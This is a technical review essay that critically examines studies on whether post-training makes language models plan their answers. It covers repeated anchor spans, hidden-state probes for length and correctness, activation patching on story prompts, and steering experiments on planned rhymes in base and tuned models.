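The 80 prompts came from the Vicuna dataset, a set of questions for chatbots, such as how to deal with stress. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt from the 7B and 70B Llama 2 base models and their RLHF versions. They used nucleus thresholds of 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the RLHF models, which make the two kinds of text about equally varied.

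For each prompt, they first found the 10-gram, a sequence of ten tokens, that appeared in the most answers. On average, it appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's answers, and the most common 25-gram, about a sentence long, appeared in a quarter of them. The 10-gram figure was almost twice the base model's, which must therefore have been a little over 30%.

Such counts miss passages that differ by a single word, and they ignore order. Li and colleagues therefore aligned the answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to line up DNA or protein sequences. Given "Python is easy to learn" and "Python is often easy to learn", such a program puts a gap opposite "often" so that the remaining words line up. The researchers dropped positions that fewer than five answers shared, then measured how often pairs of answers matched at each remaining position. The RLHF answers overlapped more than the base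 answers throughout, and most of all near the beginning and the end.

An anchor span is a string of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same place in the alignment in at least 20% of the answers. Li and colleagues ranked these strings by how many answers contained them, and then by length. They picked up to six per prompt, updating the counts after each choice so that overlapping strings didn't count twice. They then drew diagrams showing how many answers went from one span to the next, even if the text in between differed. When the prompt asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the RLHF model's answers followed the same sequence of long spans. The base model's answers showed no such structure for any of the five prompts they illustrate.

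Two collections of text can have the same number of distinct sequences and still differ in other ways. For example, a collection of ten answers, each ten sentences long, has ten distinct sentences if every answer repeats one sentence of its own ten times. It also has ten if all the answers contain the same ten sentences once each, but only this second collection has anchor spans. Restrictive sampling can make a base model repeat itself, so some of the match in distinct sequences at p = 0.7 may come from repetition within answers.

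A base model may also continue a question with more questions or a forum thread instead of an answer. Its continuations would then share few passages because they are different kinds of text. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that reliably gets the base model to answer.

### A blueprint or a concentrated distribution?

Li and colleagues propose that RLHF models follow an implicit blueprint. They hypothesise that the model steers towards passages from which it can reliably predict its own later text, and that most of the variation across answers occurs in the text between those passages.

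A simpler explanation than planning is that the model concentrates probability on a few tokens at each step. If every token of a passage is very likely given the text before it, many independent answers will contain the whole passage.

| Probability of each token | Chance of writing a given 10-token passage | Chance of writing a given 25-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 28% |
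| 0.99 | 90% | 78% |

A probability of 0.95 per token gives figures close to the 60% and the quarter that Li and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough because it assumes every answer reaches the start of the passage. The RLHF model's average probability for its top token was also nearer 0.9, but the observed figures describe the most repeated passage for each prompt, where probabilities should be above average.

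The table shows that answers that have diverged later return to the same words, but it doesn't show why. A model could produce those words without storing them in advance. Suppose it answers the Python question with a numbered list, and at the start of each item it picks the most obvious point it hasn't yet made. The prompt and the points so far largely determine that choice, however the model worded the previous item. The answers would then share the same headings in the same order, even if no hidden state during item 2 contained anything about item 4.

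The overlap at the beginnings and ends of answers is also easy to explain this way. All answers to a prompt follow the same text, so a confident model will often begin them alike. Chat answers tend to end with stock phrases, which a model can learn from sample answers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the usual decline in branching factor over an answer may mean the model is following some plan. However, they found the same decline when the prompt was random characters and there was no meaningful content to plan.

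They also took partial answers from a reasoning model, sampled new endings from the 25th or 200th token, and found that accuracy on exam questions dropped substantially. They interpret the drop as evidence that the model commits to a particular path. The drop is puzzling, and it is weak evidence of a plan. A new ending drawn from the same model with the same settings has the same distribution as the original, so average accuracy should not change unless the researchers selected the partial answers, changed the settings or scored the answers in groups.

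### What would hidden states show before an anchor span?

Under both accounts, a probe should do well inside an anchor span, where each token is easy to guess from the ones before it. The probe experiment can't distinguish between the accounts because it stopped at n = 3, and even the shortest anchor span, at 30 characters, is about seven English tokens long. The gaps between spans are much longer. If a 400-token answer contained six ten-token spans, spread evenly from its first word to its last, each gap would be 68 tokens.

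If the model follows a stored blueprint, its hidden states in these gaps should contain information about the next anchor span, even though the wording before that span still varies. If probability is merely concentrated, the states need not contain any such information until the text gets close to the span.

All 100 answers begin with the same prompt, so the hidden states at the end of that prompt are identical and can't be used to tell which answers will contain a particular span. If the span occurs in 60% of answers, a guess from the prompt alone can be right at most 60% of the time. To test for a plan, a researcher would need to probe later states, after the answers have diverged but well before the span.

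A probe could also predict the next span from the usual order of the spans. If span C nearly always follows span B, the probe only has to detect that B has occurred. The fair baseline is a predictor given the prompt, the spans so far and, ideally, the words since the last span. A probe that beats this baseline would show that the hidden state makes the coming span easier to predict, but only an intervention could show that the model uses this information to produce the span.

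*ParaScopes* (2025) comes close to such a test. It decodes the upcoming paragraph from hidden states at paragraph breaks in Llama 3.2 3B, and found about as much information as a preview of 5 to 10 tokens would give. The decoders often recovered the broad topic and sometimes more specific details. A version for recovering a longer outline gave weak results. The information also changed sharply at the paragraph break, which the paper interprets as the model making or revising its plan just in time. This fits the numbered-list example better than it fits a detailed outline stored from the start. But a decoder can miss information that is present, and a 3B model may plan less far ahead than a larger one.

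### Repeated structure in newer chat models

Later studies confirm that chat models give similar answers to open questions, though most measure similarity of meaning instead of aligning exact passages. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the sentence embeddings of every pair of answers that a model gave to the same prompt. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the model-prompt combinations.

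Different models also produced the same phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page. Shared training data or stock advertising language could explain this. An outline stored inside one model would not by itself explain why another model produced the same words.

The similarity scores need a better baseline, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts as a reference, but such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of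 the effect remains.

Neither study collected a matched set of human answers, nor did Li and colleagues' study of anchor spans. A hundred programmers explaining how Python differs from JavaScript would also make many of the same points. They would probably share fewer 25-token passages, but without human answers to compare, we can't tell how much of the repetition comes from the question.

#### Does the repetition begin with RLHF?

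Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used the same 100 prompts to follow Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 through post-training in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. Most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7 after imitation training, and preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. A similarity of 0.7 is unremarkable by itself, since it is near the median that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. But the small rise after imitation training suggests that much of the repetition precedes preference training.

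Fortier and colleagues also found strong repetition in base models. When a prompt to the Llama 3.1 8B base model began with "Sure! Happy to help." and asked for a metaphor about time, 87% of the answers compared time to a river. A plainer prompt produced more varied comparisons. So answers can recur without RLHF when the prompt makes clear what kind of text should follow. This supports the concern about Li and colleagues' base model, whose prompts may not have made clear that an answer should follow.

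They conclude that imitation training can reveal and amplify such preferences but not introduce them. Their results support only a weaker conclusion. A single training example comparing time to food had no lasting effect, but repeating the example five to seven times did have one. The most common comparison also sometimes changed between the base and tuned models. Recent base models may have been trained on chatbot answers from the web, so some of their preferences could come indirectly from other tuned models.

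*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked for one-word answers in 96 categories and compared each model's choices with those of 105 models. Most of the movement towards the common answers again came from imitation training. A one-word answer leaves no later passage to plan, so models can converge on the same answer without long-range planning.

#### Can the same outline appear in different words?

A model could follow an outline closely but word it differently each time, and a search for exact 30-character strings would miss it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for such outlines in replies to people seeking emotional support. They labelled parts of each reply with ten tactics, such as validating the person's feelings or giving advice, and searched for common sequences.

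One short template has paraphrasing and validation, followed by advice, information or more paraphrasing, with optional expressions of emotion or encouragement. It matched 88–92% of replies from three chat models and 61% of human replies. A longer template matched 83–90% of the models' replies and covered 81–92% of the text in the replies it matched. It matched 60–83% of replies in a separate sample with newer models.

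The human replies provide the comparison that the work on anchor spans lacks. Most people in the study followed the template's short version, so part of the template is a convention of supportive writing. Because the study didn't test base models, it can't show whether RLHF made the template more common.

A model could also produce tactics in a fixed order without representing the ending. Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote their templates as regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences. A simple machine can generate any such pattern by tracking its current place and following fixed rules about what may come next. In a language model, those rules could be in the weights. The hidden state during the validation stage would then need to indicate only that stage, not the advice that follows.

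Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out a plan makes a model's answers more alike. Their Think model produces a reasoning trace, which can include a plan, before it answers. When they made the model skip the trace, its answers were just as similar in meaning on nearly every task. Stories became slightly more varied, which the researchers take as a sign that the reasoning imposes some narrative templates. An explicit plan may therefore make stories more uniform, but most of the similarity between answers doesn't depend on one.

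### Does an agent have to be predictable to itself?

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that something like anchor spans is necessary. Their starting point is that mistakes accumulate over a long text. If each token has an independent probability e of being a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake in L tokens is

1 − (1 − e)^L.

With e = 0.01 and L = 300, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95%. The paper prints the formula as 1 − P(error)^ℓ, which would give a 99% chance of a mistake in a single token when the error rate is 1%. The intended point still holds if errors are independent. Li and colleagues add that the real risk is probably higher, because a model that has made one mistake continues from it.

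*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token carries the same risk. It argues that a few key tokens carry most of it, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the probability of a correct text is approximately

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. Suppose only 30 of 300 tokens carry a 1% risk and the others carry none. The chance of a mistake falls from 95% to 26%. If those 30 tokens each carry a 10% risk, however, the chance is about 96%, so concentrating the same expected number of mistakes on fewer tokens doesn't help. The paper also points out that models often correct themselves later in a text, which the formula ignores.

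An agent has good reason to use passages it can reproduce reliably, because they would reduce the number of risky tokens. But a predictable choice can still be wrong. For example, a model could give the same false date every time, with no randomness at that point.

The next step in the argument concerns control. Li and colleagues use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s for an agent that acts as well as possible:

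V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here a is an action, R is its immediate reward, and P is the probability that it leads to situation s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If actions have no effect on what happens next, planning is useless. If the agent can choose the next situation freely, it does at least as well as it would by chance:

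Σ P(s′) V(s′) ≤ max V(s′).

With three equally likely situations worth 2, 5 and 8, chance gives an average of 5 and control gives 8. If all three are worth the same, control adds nothing.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Adding a particular token always produces the same new text, so the randomness comes from how the model samples tokens, not from the world. Li and colleagues treat this as an analogy. At the start of RLHF, the model's choices are highly random and the consequences of an early choice are hard to control, so returning to passages that have already earned high rewards is safer than exploring.

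The argument explains why a model would be less random, but it doesn't require a stored plan. To choose the best next token, an agent needs only one number for each possible token, the value of the situation it leads to. Training can build these values into the token probabilities.

A model's later words can also be predictable from its hidden states without the same passages recurring across answers. For example, a model could memorise 100 unrelated answers to a prompt, each beginning with a different word, then pick the first word at random and recite the matching answer. The first token would determine the rest of the answer, yet no passage would occur in more than about 1% of answers. Anchor spans therefore need a further explanation, such as a reward that favoured the same few passages, or sample answers that contained them.

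### Must better acting mean worse prediction?

Li and colleagues suggest that the conflict between acting and predicting may be fundamental. A model that predicts documents, which they call a world model, must preserve the uncertainty of real text, so after a question it should give realistic probabilities to an answer, a joke or another question. A model that acts as an assistant, which they call an agent model, should put nearly all its probability on helpful answers. No single distribution can meet both requirements for exactly the same input.

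The input needn't be the same, though. Developers could add a marker that indicates whether to continue a document or help a user, and a large enough network could learn both behaviours. In the simplest case, they could keep the base model alongside the RLHF model and switch between them, which would mean storing twice as many weights. Li and colleagues propose a system that switches in this way.

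Their claim is limited to models of fixed capacity, where learning one task well may leave less room for the other. They don't test whether capacity limited the Llama 2 models. Sui found that tuning had a smaller effect on larger models within the same family, which is consistent with a capacity limit, but the 7B and 32B models may also have responded differently to their training. The models could also have lost accuracy because RLHF stopped rewarding them for predicting ordinary documents. If so, training on both tasks together might preserve more of that accuracy without a larger network.

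## Do tuned models' states reveal more about the whole answer before it begins?

Before a model starts writing, its hidden states might indicate that the answer will be long or wrong, even if they don't encode any particular later word. Probes for single tokens can miss this kind of information. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for it in four base models with seven or eight billion weights and in their tuned versions. The tuned models' states revealed more about an answer's length and number of reasoning steps, but the two kinds of model received different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

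### Six properties of an answer

The base models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Every model answered with greedy decoding, and the researchers recorded six properties of the answers.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Respond to general questions and requests | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps |
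| Story character | Continue a story by introducing an animal | One of four animals |
| Chosen option | Explain, then answer a multiple-choice question | One of five options |
| Correctness | Analyse and answer a hard multiple-choice question | Right or wrong |
| Factual stance | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether the stance fits the facts |

Write g(y) for the property of answer y, and h(l, x) for the hidden state at layer l from which the model goes on to produce the first token after prompt x. The researchers trained a probe f so that

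f( h(l, x) ) ≈ g(y).

Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, so it could use relationships that a linear probe would miss. The researchers tried probes on every layer of the language model, with 11 probe sizes from 1 to 1,024 hidden units. For length and number of reasoning steps, they measured how strongly the predictions correlated with the actual numbers. For the other properties they used the F1 score, which is close to accuracy here because they made the categories equally common.

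The tuned models' predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated strongly with the actual values, while the base models' predictions correlated positively but more weakly. On the other four properties, probes on both kinds of model clearly beat random guessing. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal test on the tuned Llama 3 8B and got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. Random guesses among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

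Dong and colleagues suggest that base training already teaches a model to represent the content of its answer and whether it will be correct, but that the model needs further training to represent the answer's length and number of steps. A simpler reading is that length and number of steps are conventions a model picks up from sample answers and rewards. A base model has seen questions followed by one-line replies, essays and forum threads, so it can infer less from a question about the length of what follows. The right option in a multiple-choice question, by contrast, depends on facts that the base and tuned models both learned in base training.

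Length and steps were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option in later ones. Correctness and factual stance were about equally readable at all but the first few layers. Comparing models at a single late layer, as Li and colleagues did with probes at layer 28, could therefore underestimate what a model's states contain about length.

### Did the two kinds of model face the same task?

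Tuned models received each instruction in their usual chat format, while base models received a few sample questions with answers, each answer followed by a written end marker, and then the new question. A base model's answer ended when the model wrote the marker. The length task used two samples, so the length of a base model's answer depended on those samples and on how reliably the model copied the marker, as well as on the question. Dong and colleagues discarded answers that were incomplete or longer than 1,000 tokens. This removed the worst failures, but the remaining questions may have differed between models.

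The animal task differs even more. The researchers kept the four animals that each model mentioned most often, so a base model and its tuned version could have different sets. The samples for the base models also mentioned an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel, which a base model might copy. A difference in F1 between the two models would therefore mean little here.

Within each family of tuned models, probes did better on the larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers left base models out of this test because sample answers failed to make the larger base models follow instructions, so the results can't show whether the gap between tuned and base models narrows with size.

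### How much does the prompt give away?

Sampling randomness can't explain the gap, because both kinds of model used greedy decoding. But the answers from one kind may still depend on the prompt in a simpler way.

Suppose a tuned model writes about 400 tokens when a user asks for an essay and about 50 when a user asks for a date, while its base model's answers to either request range from 50 to 400 tokens, depending on small details of wording. A probe that detects only the kind of request will predict the tuned model's lengths well and the base model's badly, even if both models' states represent the request equally well and neither represents a length. Here too, the probe does better on the tuned model because its target, now the length of the whole answer, is easier to predict.

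Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers only with random guessing. A better baseline would predict the property from the prompt's text alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) includes a basic version of this baseline. The study trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The study also removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that prompt length could linearly explain. Still, a prompt has many other features that make a task look easy or hard, such as its topic and the names of the functions it asks for.

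Dong and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, for example training on school maths problems and testing on harder ones. The correlations were weaker but still clear, and they remained stronger for the tuned models. Quirks of a single dataset therefore can't explain the result, but simple cues in the prompt still could, because a long problem with many quantities is likely to need more steps in either dataset.

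Another difficulty is that the dataset includes hidden states from partway through answers. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers got more data by cutting answers off several tokens before the important information appeared, such as the animal's name or the end of the answer, and adding the hidden states from those points. In the appendix's description, the label for reasoning steps is the number of steps remaining. If the length labels work the same way, a probe could score well just by detecting that an answer is nearly finished.

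Suppose three answers have 100, 200 and 300 tokens. For each answer, the dataset includes the state at the prompt, labelled with the full length, and the state ten tokens before the end, labelled 10. A probe that predicts 200 at every prompt and 10 near every ending would have a correlation of 0.85 with the labels, even though it couldn't tell short answers from long ones in advance. Mixing the two kinds of state could also favour tuned models, because chat answers tend to end with stock phrases that make the end easy to recognise. Separate scores for the prompt states would show whether tuned models' states reveal more about length before the answer begins.

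### The dip in the middle and the models' own estimates

If a model stored a plan at the start and followed it, a probe's accuracy should stay about the same throughout the answer. Dong and colleagues tested this by applying their probes for story character and correctness at evenly spaced points. For stories, they stopped before the word that reveals the animal. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They propose that the model begins with an overall intention, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to become clear.

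The probes' training data may also explain the dip. If most of the added states came from just before the revealing word, the data included many states from the beginnings and ends of answers but few from the middle. States in the middle could represent the same animal in a different way that the probes don't detect. Training a new probe at each point would show whether the information itself fades.

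The models were poor at estimating the length of their own answers. Dong and colleagues asked tuned models to state the number of tokens before answering and gave base models examples with the correct counts. The base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. Probes of the hidden states predicted length far better than either group's estimates. The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain more information about length than the models can report.

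The comparison favours the probes, because they trained on many of the model's own answers with exact token counts. A tuned model had no such training, and people rarely measure text in tokens. The researchers also compared each estimate with the length of an answer the model had written earlier without being asked for an estimate, and asking for one may change the answer's length.

### Does the animal probe find a plan?

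Hanna and Ameisen define planning in two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word so that it fits. They don't accept a successful probe as proof of planning. A probe tests neither part, since it can recover information that the model never uses.

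They checked this on the animal task, using the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories. For each tuned model, they kept the stories whose continuations contained one of the four most common animals, typically 600 or more. They tested Qwen3 models as well as Llama 3 8B. Probes on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reached F1 scores near 0.6, while probes on the other Qwen3 models scored below 0.5.

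The researchers then paired prompts that had led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state of the first prompt's last token with the corresponding state from the second prompt. If the state at that position determined the animal, the first story should feature an owl instead of a fox. For every model tested, the second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Some of the matches may be accidental, because a random switch among four animals would produce the second prompt's animal a third of the time.

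The stories showed little sign of backward planning either. In one continuation, the words before "fox" describe it as small and curious. Many animals fit that description, so the model could have written it without choosing the fox early.

This is good evidence against a plan held only in the last token's state, but weaker evidence against any plan at all, because the model could still read the unchanged states of the earlier prompt tokens through attention. The choice of animal might depend on several of those states, or the model might make it only when it reaches the noun, based on the story's first sentence. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that an intervention would have to change every relevant representation to have a strong effect. They also note that the intervention worked better on Llama 3 8B, the only model they share with the original study. They didn't run it on the base models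 from that study, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning makes such information more influential.

Dong and colleagues named the causal role of these representations as the main open question. Their results support the claim that one can predict parts of an answer from the prompt's hidden states, but not their stronger claim that the model plans those parts.

### From one property to a paragraph or an outline

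*ParaScopes* decodes the coming paragraph instead of a single property. It used two methods on the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B. In the first, the researchers copied the hidden states from a paragraph break into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the states to an embedding of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder turned into text. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar each result was to the actual paragraph, and had another language model judge whether the subjects were at least related.

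| How the text was produced | Average similarity | Related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| From a blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| From the copied states | 0.43 | 43% |
| From the linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| By the model with all earlier text | 0.82 | 99% |

The linear map was better than the copied states at recovering the subject, but worse at recovering details. It produced at least moderately detailed matches for 3% of paragraphs, compared with 15% for the copied states. Providing the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 17%.

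An outline test comes closer to measuring what a model's states contain before the answer begins. The researchers took the states at the line break after the prompt and trained a map to predict a short outline of the whole answer. The decoded outline matched the real one's subject at least vaguely in 61% of cases, but shared even basic details with it in only 24%. The prompts asked for a particular kind of document and gave its title, topics and approximate length, so a decoder could often get the subject right from the prompt alone. The researchers did not test a base model for comparison.

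### Length after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward length directly. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models to write answers of a requested length. For an answer of L words to a request for c words, the reward was

max( 0, 1 − |L − c| / c ).

LARFT rewards a model for matching the requested length and also trains it to count the words in its own answers. A 150-word answer to a request for 200 words earns a length reward of 0.75. The researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained on the length reward alone, and one trained with LARFT. They used linear probes to predict the length of the answer from the hidden state at its first generated token.

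The LARFT version had the highest correlation between predicted and actual length. In all three versions, the correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. The researchers interpret this as a plan for length, formed before the writing starts, and conclude that LARFT improves the plan.

The result has another explanation, because the prompts came from a benchmark that states the desired length. A model that follows the request more closely writes answers whose lengths are easier to predict from the number in the prompt. If the model's errors don't depend on the requested length, a probe that reads only that number has a correlation of

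r = s_c / √( s_c² + s_e² ),

where s_c is the standard deviation of the requested lengths and s_e that of the errors. With a standard deviation of 100 words for the requests, r is 0.71 when the errors also have a standard deviation of 100 words, and 0.96 when they have one of 30. The probe does better although the states contain exactly the same number.

Training brought answers closer to the requested length. On the benchmark's requests for fewer than 4,000 words, the average deviation was 31% for the original model, 17% after training on the length reward and 11% after LARFT. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe to predict the actual length so that it would measure the model's own behaviour and not its reading of the instruction, but the better a model obeys, the closer the actual length is to the requested one. A stronger test would be whether the state predicts how far an answer will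 deviate from the requested length. That would be difficult with their 100 prompts, since each state has thousands of dimensions.

The reward was based on word count rather than human preferences, and all three versions started from an instruction-tuned model. Even without the confound, the experiment would show that training for length can make length easier to read from the hidden states, not that RLHF does this.

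### Does reinforcement learning make correctness easier to predict?

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* compared only base and instruction-tuned models, so reward training may not have caused the tuned models' advantage there.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, isolates the reward stage, though in a very small model, a Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. The model had already learned by imitation to solve arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained it for 100 steps with a reward from a program that checks the equation, and its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. Linear probes predicted whether the model's next answer would be correct.

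| Where the probe read the state | AUC after imitation | AUC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Phrases such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random points in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The improvement appears at the end of the reasoning, just before the model states its answer. By then the model may already have found and checked an equation, so the probe could be detecting a solution already in the text. At random points in the reasoning, where the probe would have to do more forecasting, the AUC was barely above chance and didn't change. Reinforcement learning apparently made it easier to recognise a finished solution, but not to predict success earlier. When Yeung and Ramaswamy pushed the state at the end of the reasoning along the probe's direction, accuracy changed no more than it did with random directions, so the model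 may not use the information the probe detects.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed larger models through more stages, but it measured information that a model has to recall from its context, not eventual correctness. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after imitation, then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The base model failed to recall the information 194 times in 400, compared with 58 after imitation, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

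The study also tracked a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while newly trained probes showed no clear trend. This suggests that reward training can change what a model outputs without a matching change in what a probe can read, though the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

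If information about whole answers develops in the same way, most of tuned models' advantage on length would come from imitation training, when they first learn how long a good answer should be. Dong and colleagues tested only base models and finished tuned models, so their results can't confirm this. Probing the checkpoints in between for answer length, with the same prompts at each stage, would test it directly.

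## Does post-training strengthen planning that causes the output?

If a model always wrote the same token, a probe could predict every later token even though the model planned nothing. To show planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, researchers have to change what a hidden state represents and see whether the output changes with it.

A model can plan forward, by forming a representation that causes it to write a particular word later, without planning backward, by choosing the words in between to fit that later word. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the model was planning forward. But it would write "is" next whichever city it was about to name, so it needn't plan backward.

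Game-playing agents are a useful comparison because researchers know which of them contain a planner. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. They then trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One agent, MuZero, simulates sequences of moves before it acts. Predictions of MuZero's actions were 40% accurate when the network received only the current board and action, and 87% accurate when it also received the sequence MuZero had explored most.

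Two of the other agents, DRC and IMPALA, have no explicit planner. DRC, a recurrent network, behaves as though it plans, while IMPALA does not. Hidden states moderately improved the predictions for both. Chung and colleagues point out that the hidden states might contain a plan, or might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The same ambiguity applies to a language model, because its hidden states don't contain a readable list of simulated moves.

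### How to change a planned rhyme

Rhyming couplets suit intervention experiments because the end of the first line constrains a word several tokens later. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the tuned version of Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, can continue with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the hidden state at the end of the first line determines the rhyme, changing that state should change the second line's last word and perhaps the words before it.

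Steering adds a vector to the state. Researchers collect many first lines that rhyme with "brick" and many that rhyme with "pain", average the hidden states at the same position in each set, and compute

s = m ( h̄(pain) − h̄(brick) ),

where h̄ is an average state and m sets the strength. With this kind of vector added at the line break, Gemma2 9B preferred "enduring sun and rain".

Activation patching replaces the state instead, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the animal stories. Here, it would replace the state at the end of the "brick" line with the state from the end of a "pain" line. This requires only one pair of prompts, but the copied state also reflects any other differences between the two lines.

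A feature circuit gives more detail about the steps in between. To build one, researchers train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward steps:

z = f( W₁h + b₁ ), output ≈ W₂z + b₂.

Here h is the input to the feed-forward step, f is a simple nonlinear function, and z is a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The circuit is a graph of how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the score of the next token. The circuit for the "brick" line might run from a feature for the "-ick" sound to one that favours "trick". Researchers test whether the circuit is right by switching off or amplifying a feature.

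### The first causal case

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported the first causal evidence of a planned rhyme, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the example published by Anthropic, the model's developer, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

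When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended with other rhymes such as "habit" much more often. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, calling the hunger "a powerful habit" instead of comparing it to a rabbit. Injecting a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

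These results meet both conditions for planning, but they come from one chat model, so they can't show what post-training contributed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders can't reproduce the work because the model's weights are private, and that the cross-layer transcoders it used take days to train even for a modest open model. They used steering instead, which takes little enough compute to repeat on many models.

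### Base and tuned models on the same couplets

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They included both the base and the tuned version of every model except Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version. Every prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by a first line. Using the same format for base and tuned models avoids the difference in prompts that complicates Dong and colleagues' comparison.

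The lines came from ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to compute the steering vectors, with m = 1.5, and the other 20 for testing. They sampled 50 second lines for each test line. They steered only one token's state in one layer, and chose the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes.

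They measured forward planning by how often the second line ended in the intended rhyme family, which under steering was the new one. For backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving only "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model write one more word. If it produces an "-ick" word more often than chance, the earlier words of the line already favour that rhyme. The regeneration rate is the share of these added words that belong to the intended family, and they estimated chance from how often the model produced words from the other families.

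Every model's regeneration rate was above chance. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, and tuned models higher than their base versions. Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the original one. The only clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already the worst at rhyming. Regeneration rates after steering were close to those without it, so steering changed more than the final word.

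The researchers also compared the steered and unsteered predictions at every token of the second line, counting how often the most probable token changed and how often the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeded 1. Tuned models tended to score higher on these measures too, although the base Gemma 2 models had unusually high divergences.

Maar and colleagues conclude that post-training "may boost planning" and cite Li and colleagues' comparison of base and RLHF models. That comparison adds little support, because more predictable text could explain its probe result. Maar and colleagues present their paired rhyme results only in charts, which show the direction of the differences but not their exact sizes. In the text, they report that tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, most of which are larger.

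### More planning, or just better rhyming?

Tuned models could score higher on all these measures because they rhyme more often. Suppose a base model's second line rhymes 40% of the time and a tuned model's 80% of the time. Suppose also that in both models, half the rhyming lines produce the same rhyme when the last word is removed and regenerated, and non-rhyming lines never do. The regeneration rates are then 20% and 40%, even though both models prepare equally well for the rhymes they produce.

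Maar and colleagues found that all their measures correlated with rhyming ability. When they kept only cases where the models rhymed reliably, the correlations weakened, especially the one for how early in the line steering took effect. Comparing base and tuned models on couplets that both complete correctly would show whether tuning adds anything beyond better rhyming.

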